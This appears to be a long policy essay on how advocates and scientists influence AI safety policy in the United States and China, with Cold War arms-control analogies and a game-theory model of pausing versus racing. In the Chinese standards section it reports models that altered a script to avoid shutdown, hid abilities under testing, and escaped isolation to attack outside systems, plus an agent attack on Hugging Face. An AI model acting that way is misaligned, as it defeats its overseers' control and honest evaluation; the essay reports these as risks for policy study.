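People worry about losing control of AI when pollsters raise it. An AP-NORC poll found that eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 per cent thought the technology was developing too fast. Politicians therefore have public support for acting on catastrophic risk, but little reason to put it first. They can satisfy voters who dislike data centres by restricting where companies build them, which would do nothing to make a model safer. Such restrictions might slow training if enough places refused data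 centres, but companies can also build elsewhere.

### Laboratory employees

Employees of the labs have material leverage that outside campaigners lack, because companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers and can lose them quickly. They have used it for various purposes. In November 2023, for example, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days.

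Employees who worry about safety have mostly acted in smaller numbers. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned and said safety had taken a back seat to products. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to stop using contracts to silence critics and to protect staff who raise concerns. By then OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce its agreements against criticising the company. Reporters had just exposed those agreements, so the press deserves much of the credit for that decision.

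SB 53 later made part of the letter's request law, for staff who work on catastrophic risks. Federal whistleblower protection specific to AI workers has moved more slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025, and in late November 2026 Broadband Breakfast still listed whistleblower protection among the concessions the industry might make in exchange for pre-emption.

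Employees have since published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* noted in October 2026 that both workers and executives were calling on the government to intervene, particularly in the development of frontier models. The administration has not granted such requests about the pace of development.

OpenAI employees got a clearer result from a narrower protest after the Bores primary. They objected strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, nearly half of what the network spent all cycle. The network's poor publicity may also have influenced him, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. But the employees were objecting to one executive's choice, which he could reverse at no cost to the company.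 They would probably find it harder to stop a training run on which their employer's revenue depends.

### Investigations and the White House Accord

Without a federal AI law, officials can still use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its investigation of the AI labs over possible harm to consumers became public on 30 September 2026 (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The day before the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

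These cases could force companies to hand over documents that they would not release under any voluntary promise. But consumer law covers customers who are harmed or misled, and it fits badly with a danger that a company creates in its own test environment. The FTC is also an uncertain ally for advocates, because it proposed treating state AI laws as pre-empted and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force.

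The White House had meanwhile chosen to work through agreements with the companies. In August it met the main labs to settle how the government would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy because the rules were not public. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event.

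Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the four layers of oversight that the Accord asks for:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently
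- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord is voluntary. It calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt these layers, and it says that writing them into law may make sense over time. Trump signed an executive order the same day, but it mainly tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence" and imposes no duties on companies.

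On 3 December the six companies and the administration agreed on a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

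The Accord's external auditors partly meet Amodei's request for outside evaluators, but none of the four layers controls the pace of development or limits what a company may build. Companies also hire their own auditors, a conflict of interest that Utah lawmakers are trying to solve in their own bill. The Accord's reviewers report to the company's directors, whereas the Soviet Union's Helsinki promises were reviewed by other governments.

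A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter notes that if a company publicly claims to follow the Accord but does not, regulators or private parties could sue it for deception. Insurers, customers and courts may also start to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that did not sign. This gives advocates something like the moral leverage of a signed treaty, provided that outsiders can find out whether the companies kept their word.

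It is hard to say how much credit advocates deserve for the Accord. The summer's incidents, the lab chiefs' public warnings and an election five weeks away gave the White House reasons to act. Advocates had spent years describing the kinds of controls the companies agreed to, but the administration chose the version without enforcement.

### What Congress can pass

Many Democrats are promising hearings on AI companies' safety incidents in the new Congress, which opens in January 2027. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of serious incidents. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill expires with the current Congress, so she would have to reintroduce it.

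A majority is enough to hold hearings, but passing a law takes more. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would have to find at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and, with every seat filled, 290 representatives. Democrats would be 11 short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. The industry needs only enough allies in Congress to block a bill.

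The administration argues that strict rules would help China. That argument seems to have done little for Republicans in the midterms. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said "beat China" had failed in places where the party needed it to work (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). The argument still influences the president and many members of Congress. It is stronger against a pause than against a duty to report incidents, so advocates may find it easier to pass a law on disclosure than one that limits development.

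Three people on different sides of the debate discussed the prospects for federal AI legislation in Washington on 1 December. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

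As of early December 2026, no general federal rule requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk, report a safety incident or keep a dangerous model off the market. Other federal laws do apply to AI companies. Export controls restrict chip sales and were the basis for the June order against two Anthropic models, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. State laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and New York's requirements begin on 1 January.

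## How can anyone influence Chinese AI policy without independent civil society?

American advocates can turn to legislatures, elections and courts. In China nobody may found an organisation to campaign against the government's AI policy, and courts do not strike down national rules. People who want the Chinese government to take AI risks more seriously work through scientists, standards committees and companies. The state employs, funds or supervises most of these. Chinese officials now write openly about AI escaping human control, but it is hard to show how much these efforts contributed.

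### What the foreign NGO law blocks

China's law on overseas NGOs, which took effect in January 2017, gives the police control over a boomerang's first step, the contact between local activists and a foreign network. A foreign group must either register an office with the police, which requires an official Chinese sponsor, or find a Chinese partner that reports each temporary activity to the police. Chinese citizens and organisations may not accept money from a group that has done neither. The police may question a group's staff, enter its offices and check its bank accounts. About 7,000 foreign NGOs worked in China before the law, according to estimates from the time, and only several hundred have registered offices since.

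AI researchers have an advantage over human rights groups. The law's list of fields in which foreign groups may work includes science and technology but not human rights. Foreign universities and research institutes in science and engineering can also cooperate with Chinese ones under the ordinary rules for academic exchange. A foreign computer scientist can therefore discuss runaway AI with a Chinese colleague fairly easily, as long as they treat it as a technical problem, though neither of them could organise Chinese citizens to demand a halt.

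### How Chinese AI rules get made

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Matt Sheehan, 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel. Real events raise a problem, and the Party leadership's priorities determine how much it matters. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over what to do, and then ministries write the rules. The most powerful regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

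A later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the deepfake rules through this funnel. Face-swap videos caught the public's attention and then the regulators'. Between 2017 and 2020, officials took stopgap measures against particular uses and asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to study the options. The national rules that followed in 2022 use the term "deep synthesis", which researchers at the technology company Tencent had promoted because it sounded more neutral than "deepfake".

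Outsiders had a more visible effect on the 2023 rules for generative AI. The CAC's April draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. Chinese legal scholars and companies objected. The final version, in July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the deadline and exempted systems that the public cannot use.

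Experts who wanted a broader AI law have had less success. Two groups of scholars published drafts, and the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* that lawmakers added AI provisions to existing law instead. In these two cases, experts helped to loosen a rule but could not get a stronger one, as one would expect when the government also wants the industry to grow.

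### Two professions under foreign pressure

In two earlier cases, foreign criticism affected Chinese policy through a profession. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Foreign scientists condemned him at a conference in Hong Kong. More than 120 Chinese scientists had already signed a letter calling the experiment crazy and a heavy blow to the reputation of Chinese research.

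A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. Official guidelines had barred such experiments since 2003, but breaking them was not a crime in itself. A change to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting edited embryos punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The government also tightened research ethics rules in general. In 2023 ten government departments issued rules that require a second review by outside experts for some kinds of research, including highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

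Chinese biologists and officials were also angry about the experiment, and banning it did not threaten the Party, so foreign scientists cannot take most of the credit. This fits Andrew Nathan's view that foreign pressure works in China when forces inside the country push the same way. The foreign pressure was also professional, as it was on Soviet psychiatrists, because Chinese biologists wanted their foreign colleagues' respect.

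The transplant case is harder to judge. For decades Chinese hospitals took most of their organs from executed prisoners. In 2005 Huang Jiefu, a deputy health minister and transplant surgeon who had trained in Australia, admitted this at an international meeting. The Transplantation Society, the profession's main international body, tried to exclude work that relied on prisoners' organs. In 2011 a group of doctors writing in *The Lancet* urged journals and conferences to reject Chinese transplant research. China built a computer system to allocate organs, and Huang announced that from January 2015 hospitals would use only organs from voluntary donors.

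Critics doubt that this happened. In 2019 Matthew Robertson, Raymond Hinde and Jacob Lavee reported in *BMC Medical Ethics* that China's official yearly totals of deceased donors fitted a simple quadratic curve almost exactly. Other countries' totals vary far more, so they concluded that someone had probably fabricated the Chinese figures. The same year Wendy Rogers and colleagues examined 445 studies of Chinese transplants, most of them from before the reform, and found that 92.5 per cent did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners. Foreign surgeons who had worked with Huang replied that he was a real reformer who needed support against resistant hospitals. *The Washington Post* had reported in 2017 that Chinese sales of anti-rejection drugs roughly matched the official number of transplants.

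Voluntary donation has probably grown a great deal, since the Chinese public now sees donor registers and hospital coordinators that hardly existed in 2010. The claim that hospitals no longer use prisoners' organs is unproven, because China has never allowed independent inspection. The foreign doctors could withhold publication and conference places from surgeons who wanted both. They obtained a new system and a public promise, but could not check what hospitals did.

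AI researchers have less to withhold. Chinese academics want to publish abroad, but the strongest Chinese models come from companies, which need customers and chips more than journal publications.

### Scientists who advise the leadership

Some Chinese scientists who worry about advanced AI are close to the state. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping in 2024. The next year he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. MIRI, the American group that compiled it, wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

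Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the expert committee that drew up AI principles for the science ministry in 2019. One of them was "agile governance", meaning rules that officials adjust quickly as the technology changes. The same phrase appears among the principles in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's government-backed national committee for cybersecurity standards. Xue's contribution can be traced, though the World Economic Forum was already promoting the phrase in 2018, and agile governance suits a government that prefers light rules.

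A second phrase moved in a different direction, from Xi's speeches into a technical framework. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI at a session where Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi repeated the phrase in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and added that AI must always stay under human control. Two months later TC260 put the passage into its framework almost word for word.

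Xi's statements spread quickly down the system, so the useful time to advise him is before he speaks, when outsiders cannot see it happen. The authorities did not publish Zheng's lecture, so there is no way to tell whether he persuaded Xi of anything or explained a danger that Xi already had in mind.

### Expert dialogues and the people who arrange them

Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. The best known on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, starting in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or consistently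 deceive its makers.

Six months later TC260 published the first version of its framework, which included the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The Beijing meeting cannot have introduced the idea, because on 29 February 2024, less than two weeks before the meeting, the same committee had issued a technical document telling companies to be careful with AI that could deceive humans or copy itself. It is more likely that the scientists and the committee's drafters had read the same research and that some of them knew each other.

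By the time Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua had been discussing military AI for five years. The timing is consistent with the talks having influenced the leaders, but I know of no public record linking them to the agreement, and both armed forces had their own reasons to want the rule.

Dialogues depend on people who can work in both places. Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, which explains and translates Chinese safety work for foreigners and foreign work for Chinese readers. Kwan Yee Ng, a member of its staff, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In July 2025 Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework that defines warning levels and red lines for advanced models, and the laboratory then tested models against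 it. This is a clearer result than anything traceable to the dialogues, because a Chinese developer adopted a procedure that Concordia had helped write.

Concordia also runs a platform that rates the risks of leading models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's May 2026 results showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while those against loss of control were stagnating, and its August results showed that risk scores had risen severalfold. Publishing such results about Chinese models is a mild form of criticism, but Concordia does not campaign against government policy and would probably lose its access if it did.

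The China AI Safety and Development Association is closer to the state. Leading scientists launched it in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other countries had set up. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the launch a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China, but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home. The association is a network of existing institutions and cannot order a company to submit a model for testing.

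So far it has mostly organised discussions. In July 2025 it held the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A year later it hosted a closed-door evening on testing and standards for critical infrastructure, with partners listed in Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). These meetings give foreign experts a recognised Chinese body to talk to, but no Chinese rule is yet known to have come out of them.

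### Standards

Technical standards offer the clearest route from a draft to a company's daily work. TC260 answers to the CAC and brings in institutes and companies to draft the standards. TC260's AI safety group met in Shanghai in May 2026 with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

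The February 2024 technical document shows how the path works. It set out how companies should test generative AI services before registering them with the CAC, which they must do before offering many such services to the public. In 2025 the government turned the document's requirements into a national standard. Most of the tests concern political content, discrimination and privacy, while the sentence about deception and self-copying only told companies to pay attention to those risks.

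The framework is not binding, but when TC260 issued the second version, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a possible preview of later standards and regulations. TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies for the third version, released on 14 September 2026, according to the Korean analysis *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews).

Foreign researchers influenced one passage in the third version by publishing what they had found, without lobbying anyone in Beijing. In it, TC260 describes models that altered a script to avoid shutdown, models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into outside systems to improve their scores. The passage cites industry reports and names no company. The first example resembles experiments that American researchers published in 2025, and the last closely resembles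 the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months earlier.

Binding rules may follow. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Tse believes it would be the first in the world. If the final text includes tests for agents that evade control, it will be a stronger result than any statement from the dialogues, though much will depend on who runs the tests.

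### What companies have promised

In December 2024, Chinese companies made AI safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a body close to the industry ministry. Concordia AI (2025) counted 17 signatories. The commitments resemble those that Western labs and the Chinese company Zhipu had signed at the AI summit in Seoul seven months earlier, so foreign examples probably helped.

An alliance whose meetings officials attend can put more pressure on a company than a foreign campaign can. The government's main telecoms research academy, CAICT, also invites companies to take part in safety evaluations (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). But companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. More than a year after the companies signed, Concordia found that safeguards against loss of control were stagnating, which suggests that the promises had changed little on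 that subject.

### Public opinion

The Party allows public anger at companies more often than anger at the government. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a widely shared article on food delivery riders who had to break traffic laws to meet the delivery times their apps set. The CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms then required platforms to protect workers' rights when they use algorithms to assign orders and set pay and hours. Journalists and readers had put the issue on the regulators' agenda without foreign help.

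More recently, the warnings have come from the state. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security issued a guide to the safe use of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The guide got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Chinese people who worry about agents, companion apps or lost jobs can push officials to regulate them. A public movement against building more powerful AI would find officials less receptive, because leaders treat AI as a source of national strength.

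### Holding Beijing to its word

Soviet citizens quoted the Helsinki Final Act to their own officials, and Chinese scientists can do the same with many of their government's statements. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and told the UN Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against reckless competition between countries. The most useful statement is Xi's July 2026 speech, because a Chinese expert who asks for better safeguards against loss of control can now claim to be carrying out his instructions.

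But these promises are much weaker than the Helsinki ones. They set no deadlines or tests, and there is no regular meeting where Chinese diplomats must explain what the government has done. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization could in principle hold such reviews, but in 2025 Concordia found its details vague. Beijing also uses the language of safety against Washington. The third framework lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent security risks, alongside unreliable models and poisoned data.

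### Access without influence

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the framework's second version, says that academic debates seem to have had limited influence on policy. The record mostly supports this. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). By September 2026 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, was calling for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The experts' arguments had not changed much in between, but real attacks had occurred.

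Regulators named loss of control as a risk of agents in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents do not explain everything. The experts may have helped Chinese officials the way the Moscow Helsinki Group helped Western negotiators, by having descriptions of the problem ready when they were needed.

Self-censorship is harder to measure. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of its idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the Party's idea of AI risk includes threats to official ideology. Scientists can warn in state media about opaque systems and models capable of autonomous attacks, as two did in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026),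 but they cannot safely argue that censorship or surveillance is the danger. Foreigners who work with them on standards may therefore help improve controls that also serve censorship.

Some critics suspect that Beijing uses these experts for show. When China's safety association appeared, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) linked it to China's wish to be included after the other institutes had formed a network without it. McGuire goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* and expects Beijing not to negotiate on AI safety in good faith. The suspicion is reasonable for conferences and declarations, but less so for the standards work, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to gather 200 Chinese organisations to draft technical rules.

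The government has been clearest about the pace of development. After Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so Guo may have been objecting mainly to that. The next day he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). But he did not accept a slower pace, and TC260 calls innovation the first priority in the framework it published on 14 September.

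An American request to slow down, combined with chip controls, looks to Beijing like an attempt to stay ahead. Chinese scientists who repeated the request would risk seeming to side with a rival. They can more safely ask for incident reporting, tests for agents and human approval of dangerous actions, which officials already want for their own reasons.

| Question | Gene editing, from 2018 | Organ transplants, from 2005 | AI safety, from 2023 |
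|---|---|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | No: scientists could condemn He, and officials agreed with them | Yes for critics of the prison system; reformers worked inside the health ministry | Yes for public campaigns; scientists could raise technical risks |
| Did an ally state take up the cause? | No, foreign scientists did | Mostly foreign doctors, with some support from politicians | Foreign scientists did; governments mostly talked to Beijing directly |
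| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | Professional reputation | Yes, over publication and conferences | Little beyond evidence and reputation |
| Did the target change? | Yes, it made the practice a crime and widened ethics review | It built a new donation system; whether it stopped using prisoners' organs is disputed | It named loss of control as a risk and began drafting agent rules, but rejected a slower pace |
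| Would it have changed anyway? | Probably | Some reform perhaps, but more slowly | Much of it probably would have after the 2026 incidents, though experts shaped some of the wording |

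## Can pressure inside both great powers at once replace pressure from outside?

An American advocate who wants AI companies to slow down will soon hear that China would carry on without them. In Beijing, officials may see the same proposal as an American attempt to stay ahead. Advocates could respond by working on both governments at once. In each country they would try to make restraint acceptable at home, while scientists who know one another would give each side evidence that the other was serious. This approach needs no ally state, so neither great power has a foreign government to punish. American and Soviet scientists tried something similar with nuclear weapons.

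### An assurance game

Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to pause a dangerous technology or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to the government making the choice.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This government pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each government would pause if it were sure the other would too. Two outcomes are stable. If both pause, a government that switched to racing would get 3 instead of 4. If both race, a government that paused alone would get 0 instead of 2.

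Let *p* be the chance that the other government pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least two thirds. A government that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of pausing will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both paused.

Advocates at home can make racing less attractive, for example by turning voters against politicians who support it. If that lowers the value of racing by 1, to 1 + *p*, pausing becomes worthwhile once *p* reaches one third. Scientists who carry assurances try to raise *p*. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

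| Change to the original game | How likely must the other be to pause? |
|---|---|
| None | At least 2/3 |
| Racing has a domestic cost of 1 | At least 1/3 |
| Monitors expose a racer early, so pausing alone is worth 1 and not 0 | At least 1/2 |
| Domestic cost and monitors together | Any chance is enough |
| Racing alone is worth 5 and not 3 | Pausing never pays |
| Pausing together is worth 2.5 and not 4 | Pausing never pays |

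The fifth row roughly matches the view that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage. The sixth could describe Beijing's view of a pause that froze an American lead. In both cases trust does not help, because racing is better even against a rival that is certain to pause. Someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence would value racing alone at much less than 3, and would need less assurance that the rival would pause.

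### Pugwash and missile defence

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to trace how foreign scientists and peace groups influenced Soviet security policy. It concludes that they sometimes played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society and strengthening the case for moderate responses over hard-line ones.

One channel was the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. At a meeting in India in 1964, American participants argued that missile defences would lead each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet leaders were unconvinced, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

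*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) describes a Soviet assessment from that September that credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. The assessment comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group and had reason to praise its work. Soviet leaders may also have feared losing a technological contest over missile defence.

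The scientists later advised one another about politics. After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence in 1983, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, told colleagues in Moscow that the programme would lose its political support in the United States if both countries were cutting their missiles. A committee of Soviet scientists recommended cheap countermeasures and advised against copying the American system.

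### The test moratorium of 1985

Nuclear testing shows more clearly who acted first. In December 1984 the State Department rejected a testing moratorium proposed by the Center for Defense Information, a private group in Washington. The department doubted that anyone could verify a ban and said that testing helped keep the American deterrent credible. The group then wrote to Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, it heard nothing until the following July, when the Soviet ambassador came to its office with an unsigned text.

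Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-test ‘ready in week’* records that he extended the halt five times, although the United States kept testing. Six governments, including those of India, Mexico and Sweden, had urged both superpowers to stop, but had little they could withhold from either.

Scientists tried to overcome the American objection about verification. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, proposed placing seismic instruments near both countries' test sites. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recalls that he presented the idea on 22 May and that Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, had government approval by 28 May. The NRDC raised about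 $1 million in three weeks. On 9 July a joint team opened the first of three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Communist Party Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the same day, endorsed the project and ordered a *Pravda* interview and a television report, so the Party plainly wanted publicity as well as data.

That August the US House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. All three men took part in these events and may overrate their influence. The House had already urged test ban talks in February, and the American movement for a nuclear freeze had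 drawn about a million people to a rally in New York in 1982.

The Senate did not agree, and the Soviet halt ended. In December 1986, senior Soviet officials proposed that Moscow resume testing after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February. By September the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*), although the two governments had just agreed to open talks on ending testing.

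In terms of the game, the Soviet government had paused alone for almost 19 months. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, draws on Evangelista's history to warn that hard-liners on each side helped justify those on the other, and that reformers whose concessions went unanswered risked losing credibility, or even power.

### Kazakhstan, and the American halt of 1992

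In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from two tests at Semipalatinsk. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests, and the movement that followed took the name Nevada-Semipalatinsk to show solidarity with Americans who opposed testing in Nevada. Miners threatened to strike. The military cancelled most of the tests it had planned at Semipalatinsk that year and carried out its last one there in October. Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991. The armed forces still tested once more, in the Russian Arctic in October 1990, so the movement had closed one site but had not decided Soviet policy on testing.

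In 1992 Congress passed a temporary moratorium on nuclear testing, and George H. W. Bush signed it into law that October. The law allowed a few more tests after the moratorium but banned all testing from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt, even after China tested in October 1993, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since the moratorium began. The law also required negotiations on a full ban, which produced the 1996 treaty that the United States and China both signed. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, which made it much easier for Congress to give up testing.

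| Question | Soviet testing, 1985–1991 | American testing, 1985–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | Ordinary citizens were until the late 1980s; leading scientists had access to Gorbachev | No, though they could not persuade Reagan |
| Did an ally state take up the cause? | Six smaller governments did, but foreign scientists were more important | The same six did; the most useful offer came from Moscow, a rival |
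| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | Very little beyond moral pressure | Very little beyond moral pressure |
| Did the target change? | It stopped for 19 months, resumed, and stopped again after October 1990 | Not until 1992 |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Gorbachev might have stopped testing anyway, but would probably not have admitted foreign instruments | Probably, once the Cold War was over |

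### Hard to enter, quick to act

Velikhov got the stations approved in six days, while American supporters of a moratorium needed six years to get one through Congress. Evangelista explains the difference by how each state makes decisions. Outsiders have few ways into a centralised state, but once they persuade someone near the top, the leadership can act quickly. A decentralised state offers many ways in and many places where opponents can stop a proposal. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, also attributes the networks' uneven success in the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States largely to such differences.

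*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) uses this to explain why activists became freer after 1989 but less able to get their policies carried out. But when activists persuade only one leader, he can reverse his decision as quickly as he made it, or a successor can reverse it.

Evangelista doubts that the lesson applies well to China. Soviet leaders had a reason to limit an expensive competition because their economy was in relative decline, whereas China's has been gaining on the American one. Soviet scientists' foreign contacts were valuable because they were rare, while Chinese and American scientists meet often. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have the same access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. Today's expert dialogues on AI include some well-connected Chinese scientists, but nobody has shown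 that they can secure a decision from the leadership as Velikhov did.

### Cheating and verification

The Soviet assessment of 1972 also listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the results of Pugwash. The Soviet Union signed the convention that year and then expanded a huge secret programme that violated it. One of its main promoters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, through which Velikhov later organised the test site project. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

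Scientists can therefore pass on false assurances as well as true ones, and they may not know which are which. The test ban was different because foreigners could check it with their own instruments. Even then, once testing resumed, the Soviet military had the Kazakh stations switched off around each test, and they were out of action about half the time.

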